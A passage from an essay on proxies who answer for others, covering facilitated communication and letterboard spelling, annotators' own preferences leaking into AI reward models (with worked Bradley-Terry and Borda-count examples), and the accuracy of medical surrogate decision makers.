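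Steven Li, from Philadelphia, is a much more recent example. In *Warnings From a Former Believer* (Li, 2026), he describes volunteering after hearing *The Telepathy Tapes*, a podcast that claims some autistic spellers can read minds. He joined someone who had been spelling for six years. Li's job was to hold a wireless keyboard in the air and move the right key closer to the speller's finger. If the answer was HAT and the finger stalled over G, he moved the keyboard so that H was in front of it. He thought of this as help with apraxia, and within about half an hour they could answer any of the lesson's questions.

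By the third session, Li had noticed that whenever he held the keyboard still or looked away, the speller made mistakes or stopped. In the fourth, the speller typed "FINALLY A REAL FRIEND". Li was shocked, because a different speller, who didn't know this one, had greeted him with exactly those words a month earlier. After watching the Frontline documentary, he concluded that he had been talking to himself.

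Li never took a blind test, and his account appears on a campaigning website, so it is weaker evidence than Boynton's. But the repeated greeting resembles a trial in which only the facilitator has seen the picture, because as far as anyone knows, Li had come across the phrase before and the speller hadn't.

Every fifteen minutes or so, the speller also picked up a laptop, typed the title of a particular cartoon episode into YouTube without help, and went straight to the same scene. This is the clearest sign of a preference in Li's account. The guidebook Li was following classed this kind of typing as a "low cognitive output", unlike open conversation, which supposedly required a partner.

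Li now warns parents that a child who cries, hits, runs away or says "No spelling" doesn't want to spell. Four sessions with one person can't show that this is true of every child. He has a stronger case against treating such resistance as a symptom of apraxia, because doing so leaves the child with no way to refuse. Boynton had made a similar mistake when she took Betsy's hitting and scratching as evidence about the family rather than about the session.

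### Four meanings of retraction

News of a "retraction" in this field could refer to any of four events.

| Event | Example | Reason given | What it shows about authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person recants | Boynton gives up FC | Her blind test | She wrote the answers in the test, which discredits her other messages |
| A journal retracts a paper | *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracts D.J.'s article | Duplication | Nothing |
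| An institution withdraws support | Boynton's school system stops using FC | Boynton persuaded it | Nothing directly about other pairs |
| A study never reaches print | A 2018 test of a mother and her son | The mother revoked her consent | Nothing, though the test itself had found no authentic communication |

Stubblefield and D.J. had both published in *Disability Studies Quarterly*. After the conviction, the journal announced that it was reviewing papers by Stubblefield, and it later retracted the article credited to D.J. A retraction for duplication normally means that much the same text has appeared elsewhere. It is not a challenge to D.J.'s authorship, and it doesn't usually affect the other version.

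The 2018 study, a test of rapid prompting, was due to appear in the *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders* but was withdrawn. The researchers had planned to recruit several families but ended up with one. According to The Transmitter, the mother had told others in the community that she was taking part, so a paper about a single pair would have identified her. *Actually there are published authorship results for S2C/RPM… and they aren't good*, a post on the critics' website, also reports that she complained about her identity, but attributes the withdrawal to minor lapses that the university found, including a researcher's expired ethics certificate. Neither explanation casts doubt on the result. The mother's worry about privacy was reasonable, but it is unfortunate that other families considering the method can't read the full study.

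No journal appears to have retracted any of the founding papers on FC, including Douglas Biklen's enthusiastic 1990 article. Journals usually retract papers for fraud, serious error or unethical conduct, and leave it to later research to refute honest mistakes. This works better for a theory about apraxia than for a quotation, because a reader who finds a typed remark under a child's name in an old paper may see no warning that the child probably didn't write it.

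### Why the methods keep spreading

Letterboard methods have grown quickly despite this history. Spelling to Communicate, which Elizabeth Vosseller founded, has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries, according to Oman Observer. More than 20 advocacy groups promote letterboard methods. Soma Mukhopadhyay, who developed rapid prompting, charges one Texas family $110 for a 45-minute session. She has worked with thousands of nonspeaking people and says only around 15, less than 1%, went on to write or type by themselves.

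Both founders admit that a partner can steer the answers. Mukhopadhyay says she often sees parents do it, but thinks it would be wrong to "come in between the parent and the child". If she is right about what she sees, she is letting those parents keep believing in messages their children may not have written.

The way people learn the method may also strengthen belief in it. Jim Todd, a psychologist who has attended FC workshops as a critic, told The Daily Orange that facilitators are supposed only to restrain the typist's impulsive movements. In his experience, the parents who do only that are the ones who say they can't make it work. They presumably give up, and few people who hear about the method from parents who unknowingly do more, and so get fluent sentences, meet those who quit.

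Even a failed blind test can look like a success. KFF Health News describes how the host of *The Telepathy Tapes* showed the speller and the facilitator different things, and the speller typed what the facilitator had seen. The podcast presented this as mind-reading. Shane got the same result in the Wheaton case and concluded that the facilitator was the author.

The 2026 bestseller *Upward Bound* is by Woody Brown, whose mother, Mary, holds his letterboard. Publishers Weekly's *Spring 2026 Writers to Watch* (2026) reports that she attended all his classes at Columbia University and helped him compose his manuscripts. Critics point out that she is a former Hollywood script analyst, and that the letters he appeared to touch on television didn't spell the words she spoke. She has said that she reads each sentence back to him and adds nothing. UCLA's *Alumnus Woody Brown is now a New York Times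 bestselling author* says without qualification that he wrote the book using the board.

The novelist Rivka Galchen, who taught Brown at Columbia, acknowledged that people naturally wonder about cueing. But she told Publishers Weekly that she had no more doubt about his work than she would about another student "having their boyfriend write their work". The comparison doesn't quite fit, because everyone accepts that the other student can write and could ask them to produce a page alone. Whether Brown can write such sentences at all is in dispute. The quality of the novel can't settle that, since a talented mother could also have written it. Asking him a few questions about something Mary Brown hadn't seen would be much more informative.

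Letterboard users have also gained official influence. In January 2026 the US health department named new members of the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which helps set federal research priorities. The new members included two nonspeaking adults, Elizabeth Bonker and Caden Larson, and a certified Spelling to Communicate practitioner. In April the committee adopted a resolution that included wording from Bonker and called "robust" communication programmes essential for autistic people. Bonker wants government agencies to pay for training in assisted spelling.

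Bonker typed her answers to KFF Health News on a keyboard held by her mother, Virginia Breen. Asked why she still needed her mother to hold it after 23 years, she typed that she could manage alone in some settings, but not in interviews with strangers. That may be true, but if Breen were choosing the words, the committee would be recording a mother's views as those of a nonspeaking autistic adult. Nonspeaking people have good reason to want seats on such a committee, and for the same reason it matters whose views the people in those seats are expressing.

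In June 2026 the National Autism Center joined the American associations that already rejected letterboard methods, saying that nobody had shown the messages came from the disabled person. The Association of Health Care Journalists now advises reporters to describe the method openly and mention the facilitator's role. Supporters of spelling attacked a New York state senator for proposing that a disability rights bill pay only for "verified" communication methods.

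At least one American court has also considered the evidence. Parents in Lower Merion, Pennsylvania, sued their school district for refusing to provide a communication partner for their son, and the judge ruled for the district in 2022. One of the boy's teachers had taken questions from a history exam to his spelling clinic and watched him answer them. The critics' post quotes her evidence that the answers were wrong until the partner asked for the answer key, and then "were coming out correctly". Her observation was informal, and the boy had seemed anxious before the partner saw the key. But it is hard to see why his knowledge of history should depend on whether his partner had seen the answers.

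Some people argue for trying these methods anyway because a capable person could otherwise go unheard for life. Strauss (2026), in *Why Wouldn't You Try It?*, published by the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, argues that it is dangerous *not* to believe in spelling. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, makes a more cautious version of this argument. She wants researchers to weigh the risk of influence against the risk of underestimating people who do understand language, and she is running her own blind tests. This seems like the right response, because the risk of underestimating people is a good reason to find out quickly who can spell, but it doesn't justify treating untested messages as evidence of what someone wants in the meantime. Amy Lutz, a historian whose son speaks very little, objects to the time spelling takes. She told KFF Health News that people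 who spend their days spelling miss out on evidence-based education.

### What happens to the records

A message may already be part of a police file, a school plan or a journal article by the time someone discovers that a facilitator wrote it, and those records aren't automatically corrected. In England, three autistic students at a specialist college accused its deputy headmaster of abuse through FC. Police dismissed the allegations, but the law required them to stay on his record. The allegations came up in a new background check in 2005, and he lost his job. In 2008 the High Court accepted that there was "strong doubt" about them but refused to have them removed.

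The allegations really had been typed on a keyboard, but an accurate record can still mislead in this way. The file should have prominently noted who was supporting the typist, whether that person already suspected abuse, and whether anyone had tested the pair, because these details are easy to record at the time and very hard to reconstruct later.

Sometimes it is better to keep doubtful messages than to delete them. The Wheaton messages were useless as evidence about Betsy's family, but they revealed a good deal about what Boynton feared. An archivist could keep them and change the author's name, or record that the author is unknown.

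Preferences are sometimes easier to correct than accusations, because the person can show what they want in other ways. Portia Iversen, who helped bring rapid prompting to the United States, asked her son Dov what he wanted for breakfast. According to a passage of her memoir quoted in the critics' post, he might type "eggs" and refuse them, then type "pancakes" and refuse those too. He could have changed his mind, or found it hard to control what he did. But a carer who had to choose would do better to rely on his refusal than on the typed order.

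Records are hardest to correct when other work relies on them. Springer Nature has retracted 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters that used a collection of more than 2,900 photographs of children, labelled as autistic or not autistic. According to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, nobody had verified the diagnoses or obtained proof of the guardians' consent. The publisher could find the affected publications because they shared an identifiable dataset. A facilitated remark about what autistic people want is much harder to trace once it has passed into a book, a training course and then a policy.

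The same problem can arise with feedback used to train AI. A developer who learns that some annotators reported their own tastes as the users' can delete those labels. But a reward model already trained on them will keep scoring answers the same way until someone retrains it, and so will any copy that another team has downloaded.

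## A model of what a proxy's answer contains

A developer who wants to delete the labels that reflect annotators' own tastes has to find them first, and a single label doesn't show whose taste it reflects. Over many answers it becomes possible to tell, as long as somebody has also asked the represented person. A simple equation describes how the two people's preferences might combine:

answer = *w* × (proxy's own preference) + (1 − *w*) × (represented person's preference) + noise

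Here a preference is a number that is positive if the person prefers option A to option B, negative if they prefer B, and further from zero the more they care. The own-preference weight, *w*, measures how strongly the proxy's answer depends on their own preference when the represented person's preference stays the same. A proxy with a weight of 0 reports what the represented person wants, apart from random slips, and a proxy with a weight of 1 reports their own preference.

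Apart from noise, the answer is wrong by *w* times the gap between the two people's preferences. Substitution therefore does no harm when they want the same thing, but a proxy with strong feelings can distort an answer even at a low weight. The weight does not indicate motive, since a liar and a sincere facilitator could both have a weight of 1.

### Truth and bias

The equation is a simplified version of the truth and bias model, which the psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny published in 2011. In their model, the truth pulls a judgement one way and a bias may pull it another, and researchers estimate the strength of each pull separately:

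judgement = constant + *t* × truth + *b* × bias + noise

For a proxy, the truth is the represented person's preference and the bias is the proxy's own preference, so *b* is the own-preference weight. The simpler equation is the case where the constant is zero and *t* and *b* add up to 1.

That assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but it can fail. For example, a proxy who ignores their own taste and guesses at random has a *b* of zero and a *t* of zero. The simpler equation also leaves out the constant, so it can't account for a cautious proxy who might push every answer toward the safer option, whatever either person prefers. Researchers who have asked both people should estimate *t* and *b* separately.

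West and Kenny's model also allows a proxy to be right either by picking up what the other person wants or by relying on their own view when the other person happens to share it. A count of correct answers doesn't separate the two.

### Why agreement is a poor score

Suppose a proxy answers 100 yes-or-no questions on someone's behalf. The two people have the same preference on 80 of the questions and opposite preferences on the other 20. Three very different proxies might score as follows:

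| What the proxy does | Right on the 80 shared questions | Right on the 20 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only their own preferences | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reports the person's preferences, but slips one time in five | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Makes no slips, but substitutes their own preference half the time | 80 | 10 | 90 |

A proxy who never thinks about the other person scores 80%, and so does one who knows the person well but is careless. The proxy with the best score substitutes their own preference half the time, but most of those substitutions go undetected because the two people agree.

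Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the agreement expected if two people answered independently. If both people in the example answer yes half the time, the proxy who reports only their own preferences still gets a kappa of 0.6, which many researchers would call respectable. The score is high because the two people have similar tastes, which kappa doesn't correct for.

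It is better to look at the 20 questions where the proxy's and the person's preferences differ. On a yes-or-no question of this kind, any wrong answer matches the proxy's own preference, so a slip looks the same as substitution. The questions where their preferences agree can be used to estimate the slip rate, because a wrong answer there can only be a slip. Suppose a proxy gets 10% of those questions wrong and gives their own preference on 12 of the 20 others. Slips alone would explain about two of the 12. Solving 0.1 + 0.8*w* = 0.6 gives an own-preference weight, *w*, of about 0.63, though with only 20 questions that estimate is very rough.

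Questions on which the proxy and the represented person differ can show whose preference an answer reflects, much as mismatched trials in tests of facilitated communication show whose knowledge it reflects. In those trials, an experimenter can create the difference by showing each person a different picture. Preferences are harder to assign, so researchers usually have to ask both people and hope they disagree often enough.

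### From a label to a reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for how often people choose one thing over another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard version, in which every response to a prompt has a score, called its reward:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

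If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is 1 higher, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is 1 lower, 27%. Under the formula, people judge the quality of each response with some random error, so they often choose the worse response when the two are close in quality but seldom when they are far apart.

Training runs the formula backward. The developers have the choices and look for the rewards that would make those choices most probable. For a single pair, let *f* be the share of labels that favour A, and let *d* be the gap in reward. The average penalty that training tries to minimise is

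−*f* × ln(*p*) − (1 − *f*) × ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability the formula gives for a gap of *d*. The slope of this penalty with respect to *d* is *p* − *f*, so the penalty is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed share. That happens at *d* = ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)). The reward model matches the labels, and it has no other information about what anybody wanted.

In the earlier condolence note example, draft A is long and warm, and draft B is short and formal. The customer's preference is −1, the labeler's is +1, and the labeler gives their own preference a weight of 0.7.

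1. The customer would choose the warm note 27% of the time.
2. The labeler's answers centre on 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.
3. The labeler therefore chooses the warm note about 60% of the time.
4. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of the warm note.

The customer wanted the short one, and the reward model has learned the reverse.

The result doesn't depend much on how substitution happens. The equation assumes that the labeler blends the two preferences in every answer. If the labeler instead follows their own taste completely in 70% of cases and the customer's in the rest, the label rate is 59% instead of 60%.

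With preferences of −1 for the customer and +1 for the labeler, the order reverses once the weight passes one half. If the labeler's preference is stronger, say +3, it reverses at just over a quarter. Lower weights still shrink the gap. At 0.4, the labeler in the original example still favours the short note, but the reward model learns a gap of only 0.2, while the customer's was 1.

Later training can make a small mistake much larger. Halpern and colleagues describe the ideal result of that training, in which each response's original chance is multiplied by the exponential of its reward times a setting that controls how strongly training favors higher rewards. If the language model starts out equally likely to write either note and the setting is 10, a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the warm note by about 55, so the model writes it 98% of the time. Many developers also keep only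 the majority verdict on each pair, which would record a 60–40 split simply as a win for the warm note.

### More proxies, narrower error bars

With 100 independent labels like these, the 95% interval for the share favouring the warm note runs from about 50% to 70%. With 10,000 labels, it runs from about 59% to 61%, and neither interval includes the customer's true figure of 27%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) develops error bars for a single reward learned from people who differ in how rationally they choose. The error bars help judge whether there are enough labels. But they describe uncertainty about the reward that best explains the labels, so they can't reveal a bias that all the labelers share.

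Adding proxies with different tastes can help. Suppose half the labelers have a preference of +1 and half have −3, so that their average is the customer's −1. At a weight of 0.7, the labelers as a group choose the warm note about 34% of the time. That is still too high, but the reward model now ranks the notes in the right order. The improvement depends on the labelers' tastes falling on both sides of the customer's, and a developer who hasn't asked any customers won't know whether they do.

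Taking the median instead of the average protects against a few badly biased proxies, but it can fail when many are biased. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, studied a different kind of proxy, namely sources of data about a web user such as ratings, behaviour and AI-written profiles. They proved that if the biases can take any size and direction, the median reliably recovers the direction of a preference only when a strict majority of the sources are unbiased. Without that majority, two different sets of preferences can produce identical data. When they applied their method to Amazon data, it rarely justified a firm conclusion about even the direction of a preference.

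Likewise, if three of five labelers share a taste the customer lacks, the median answer will probably come from one of those three.

### When one's own preference is good evidence

Consulting one's own taste can still be rational. A labeler who knows nothing about the customer knows what one person prefers, which is some evidence about what people in general prefer.

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes calculated how much a person's own preference should change their estimate of how many people share it. Suppose someone considers every share of people preferring A, from 0 to 100%, equally likely, then notices that they prefer A themselves. That would be more likely in a population where A is popular, so they should weight each possible share in proportion to its size. This raises the average from one half to two thirds. In general, after seeing *k* out of *n* people choose A, the best estimate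 is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), as Krueger and Clement (1994) explain in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. When people know only their own preference, *k* and *n* are both 1, so the estimate is 2/3.

By the same reasoning, somebody who prefers B should put A's share at one third. Two sensible people can therefore differ by 33 points in their estimates of how many people prefer A. In a 1977 experiment, Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "Repent". Those who agreed thought 63.5% of their peers would do it, and those who refused thought 23.3% would. The researchers called this the false consensus effect, but by Dawes's calculation most of the 40-point gap is reasonable.

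In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their own spouse. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own views more weight, because they were bad at finding and using other clues. But 63% of those predicting consumers gave their own views too much weight, compared with 24% of those predicting spouses and 16% of those predicting fellow students.

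That difference matters for AI feedback because Dawes's calculation assumes that the proxy is a random draw from the population in question. A graduate student is roughly a random draw from graduate students, but not from American consumers. A labeler who judges answers for people in another country, or of another age, may be closer to Hoch's consumer case, but nobody can tell without asking those people.

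Projection also becomes less sensible as people learn what others chose. After 20 people have all agreed to wear the board, one's own choice should move the estimate by only about 4.5 points. Krueger and Clement tested this on students, who read about the sandwich-board study and imagined meeting participants who had agreed. With no such information, students who would have worn the board themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who wouldn't. When students heard about 20 participants who had all agreed, the gap was still about 15 points.

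In another of their experiments, students estimated how many people would agree with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", after seeing one randomly chosen person's answer. The students' own answers shifted their estimates by 21 points and the other person's by less than 10, although each answer was a sample of one. Warning students about the bias didn't reduce it, and neither did showing them the true percentage after every estimate.

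Engelmann and Strobel (2004) were more optimistic in *The False Consensus Effect*. They define a truly false consensus effect as giving one's own decision more weight than that of a random person from the same population. To test for it, they had German students in groups of four each decide whether their group would play a lottery, then guess how many of the 12 students in the other groups had chosen to play. An exactly correct guess earned 15 euros. When the screen showed how many in their own group had chosen the lottery, students gave their own choice less weight than the others'. When they had to work out that number from their winnings, which took only simple arithmetic, the false consensus effect appeared in every group.

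Engelmann and Strobel attribute the bias to a failure to process information rather than to self-centredness. Krueger and Clement's students showed the bias even with the information in plain view, so this can't be the full explanation, but they were answering hypothetical questions and weren't paid for accuracy. The lottery result seems the better guide to paid work. It is also mildly encouraging, since it suggests that proxies will use facts about the represented person if they are given them. Labelers mostly have to infer what a customer is like from the wording of a prompt, which is the condition in which the bias returned.

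Projection causes a further problem when developers pool the answers. Suppose 70 of 100 labelers like the warm note and the other 30 like the short one, and all 100 must choose the one the customer would prefer, knowing nothing about the customer. Each labeler's best guess is their own favourite, so the dataset records 70 votes for the warm note and 30 for the short one. Each should have been only about two-thirds sure, but the labels don't record that doubt. The developer ends up treating a survey of what labelers like as evidence about customers. Every labeler's own-preference weight is 1 even though each reasoned correctly, so a high weight shows whose preferences the data contain but doesn't prove bad judgement.

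### Hidden differences among annotators

The worked example had one customer and one kind of labeler, but real datasets combine data from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns from this mixture. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives. The annotator's identity is one example, because developers combine the labels anonymously.

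They proved that with unlimited data the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another response. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training stops when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, as with the single pair above. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so responses that win more often must end up with higher rewards.

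Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance (−1), while the other 20% find it extremely valuable (+10). The average value is +1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But only 20% of the votes favour it, so the reward model learns to leave it out. If the poorer students valued the information at only +1, the average would be −0.6 and leaving it out would be right. The votes would look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons alone.

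Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tried it on a public dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without indicating to the model which were which. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness labels and 77% when it was trained on only the harmlessness labels. When it was trained on both, they explained 53%, a drop that correctly indicated the model was missing information that affected the labels.

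They also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of their method, which judged each response by the bottom of its range, preferred it 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

This method detects hidden disagreement, so it would help little with the condolence note. If every labeler likes warm notes and has a weight of 0.7, there is none to detect, and the model will give a wrong answer with high confidence.

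*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem, because the most popular method of training directly on comparisons also follows Borda count. In one example, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium. The method favours medium summaries, although long or short ones would give more satisfaction on average. The ranking can also depend on which alternatives were in the comparisons. In another example, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two, and unlimited data wouldn't have prevented it.

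Shirali and colleagues found that just knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows a useful correction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that choices between two responses can't show what types of annotator a dataset contains, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more.

Borda count can also pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this defect, which is familiar from elections. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) starts instead from the pairs on which people agree, where a single reward model is more reliable. Those pairs are a sensible place to look for shared safety standards, provided the crowd includes the people whose safety is at stake.

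Nearly all this work treats a label as the annotator's own preference and studies how to combine labels from people who disagree. With proxies, the hidden context also includes whose preference each label reflects. One labeler may try hard to imagine what the customer wants while another picks their own favourite, and an annotator's name or age won't show who did which.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training a model to infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's own comparisons. For the condolence note, the customer would have to compare a few drafts personally, because if a labeler did so on the customer's behalf, the model would adapt to the labeler's preferences.

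## Surrogates whose answers can be checked: medicine and politics

At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5% of the patients can make that decision themselves (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020, *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*). A surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for the others. Most surrogates represent people who could once speak for themselves, so researchers can ask both people the same questions while both can still answer.

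If the patient left written instructions, called an advance directive, the surrogate should follow them. Otherwise the surrogate should use substituted judgement, which means making the choice the patient would have made. A surrogate who knows too little about the patient's wishes to do that should choose whatever seems best for the patient.

### The same questions, asked separately

In the standard experiment, the patient considers a hypothetical illness and says whether they would want a particular treatment. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) gives the example of a patient who has had a major stroke and spent months in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine.

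*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than others, and neither did those who had already discussed treatment with the patient. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that asked about dementia or other cognitive impairment, and reports a median accuracy of 71%.

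These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would be right. In a 2013 study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted 76.5% of the patients' choices correctly. They were right 96% of the time about whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who always predicted "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time.

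A more informative test compares surrogates' predictions for patients who wanted a treatment with their predictions for patients who didn't. A surrogate who knew nothing about the individual patient would predict "yes" equally often for both groups.

| Offer | Surrogates predicting "yes" when the patient wanted it | Surrogates predicting "yes" when the patient didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug | 191 of 195 (98%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
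| Procedure to remove the clot, instead of the drug | 2 of 19 (11%) | 9 of 181 (5%) |
| Place in an ordinary randomised trial | 9 of 43 (21%) | 18 of 157 (11%) |

The surrogates seem to have known a little about what the patients wanted, but they failed to identify 17 of the 19 people who would have chosen the procedure. In a fourth scenario, about a more flexible kind of trial, their predictions were no better than chance.

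### What a stranger could have guessed

*Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) is one of the largest studies and used interviews with 2,750 married couples, mostly in their sixties, from a long-running survey of people who had graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Both spouses imagined having a serious illness with very low chances of survival. In one version they had severe, constant pain but a clear mind, and in the other they had little pain but could barely speak, walk or recognise people. Both said whether they would want to continue all treatment or stop everything that prolonged life, and one spouse in each couple also predicted the other's answer.

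| | Pain | Cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's prediction was correct | 74.1% | 87.0% |
| Expected by chance | 68.8% | 85.5% |
| The couple wanted the same thing | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Spouses who wanted to stop treatment | 79.9% | 92.5% |

If surrogates had simply reported their own preferences, they would have been right about 71% of the time in the pain scenario and 87% in the cognitive impairment scenario. The real surrogates did about three points better for pain and no better for cognitive impairment. Predicting "stop" for everyone would have been more accurate than the husbands and wives were in both scenarios.

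The surrogates knew something about their spouses that the stranger didn't, but less than a score of 74% suggests. The percentages for the pain scenario imply that they recognised roughly a third of the spouses who wanted treatment to continue, and wrongly attributed that wish to about a sixth of those who wanted to stop. The stranger would have recognised none of the people who wanted to go on living, a mistake that could be fatal for them. Surrogates also did better than the facilitators at O.D. Heck, who passed on nothing clearly correct about what only the typists had seen.

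Some researchers have proposed using the stranger's method deliberately. A patient preference predictor is a statistical model that uses the choices of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. The simplest version predicts the most common choice for every patient. Smucker, Houts and colleagues reported an early test of this version in *Modal preferences predict elderly patients' life-sustaining treatment choices as well as patients' chosen surrogates do* (2000). It did as well as the surrogates, who were right about 75% of the time, according to Clayton and colleagues.

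This kind of predictor substitutes the majority's wishes for the patient's, rather than a surrogate's, so it doesn't help a patient who disagrees with the majority. It would probably be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the family, especially if it could also use what the patient had said or chosen before.

Patients' own preferences can also change. Moorman and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of participants changed their preferences about life-sustaining treatment within two years. A surrogate who remembers exactly what the patient said two years ago could therefore still be wrong about what the patient wants now.

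### Which way the errors lean

In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions about Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues asked surrogates what they would want for themselves as well as what the patient would want. They studied 60 college students, who made predictions about a parent, and 361 elderly outpatients with the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients', and most of the wrong predictions matched what the surrogate would have wanted. But surrogates who predicted the choice they would make themselves were right more often than those who predicted the opposite, as one would expect when families tend to agree.

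Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, found the same tendency among surrogates for seriously ill hospital patients. They looked only at wrong predictions and compared each with what the surrogate wanted *for the patient*. Of 144 surrogates who were wrong about whether the patient wanted resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted the choice they hoped the patient would make. Of 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, 88.4% had done so.

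On a question with two options, a careless slip would also match the surrogate's own wishes whenever the surrogate and the patient want different things. If fewer than half the pairs wanted different things, which seems likely, slips alone can't explain the 88.4%. The resuscitation figure is weaker evidence because it isn't far above half.

Some surrogates knowingly override the patient's wishes. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom liked the idea of a statistical predictor of patients' preferences. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. By contrast, Batteux and colleagues found that surrogates who did intend to follow their partner's wishes could not fully set aside their own.

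Moorman and colleagues also estimated how strongly the surrogate's and the spouse's preferences each affected the surrogate's answer. Their statistical model treats each person's two answers about themselves as imperfect signs of a general attitude to life-prolonging treatment. The surrogate's prediction changed by 0.87 units for each unit of difference in the surrogate's own attitude, and by 0.17 for each unit in the spouse's. These add up to about 1, so the simple proxy equation fits well, and the surrogates' own-preference weight is about 0.84.

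That figure may be too high. The surrogates answered for themselves and for their spouse in the same survey, so someone who tends to give the same answer to every question would seem to be projecting. The model adjusts for this within each scenario, but not for a general habit across both. The 0.17 is small but about four times its standard error, so the surrogates' answers did reflect the spouse's real attitude to some extent.

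The pattern was much the same for husbands and wives, and for surrogates with and without legal authority to decide. Even having a spouse who had been seriously ill made no difference.

### Whether talking about it helps

Families can discuss these decisions in advance, but the evidence that this makes surrogates more accurate is mixed. Moorman's team found no benefit. Clayton and colleagues list a 1998 study of 300 pairs in which surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care. Families who talk about death may also understand each other better in other ways, so researchers need to assign the discussions at random to test whether the discussions themselves help.

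In the best-known trial, *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, along with their chosen surrogates, to five groups. In one group, surrogates predicted the patient's preferences unaided. In the other four, they first read a directive the patient had completed, about either specific medical situations or general values, and in two of those groups they also discussed it with the patient. Neither reading nor discussing the directive made the predictions significantly more accurate. But in pairs where the patient had not previously completed a directive, discussion made people feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

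Other results are mixed:

- Matheis-Kraft and Roberto had 30 older women discuss their values with their surrogates. These pairs agreed significantly more than 30 comparison pairs on only three of 30 decisions, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*.
- A Portuguese trial with 58 pairs, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (2022), found that agreement improved on eight of 12 questions after a doctor led a discussion, and on three of 12 without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was small enough to miss a real benefit.
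- Health workers at dialysis centres had more success with a planning programme, in a trial with 426 pairs described in *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (2024). Pairs in the programme agreed more about the goals of end-of-life care than those who received the usual care.

The dialysis result is encouraging, and the trial was slightly larger than Ditto's. But a discussion can increase agreement either because the surrogate learns what the patient wants or because the patient adopts the surrogate's preference. A patient might have good reasons for doing that, since many people care what their family thinks, but it wouldn't make the surrogate better at judging what the patient wants.

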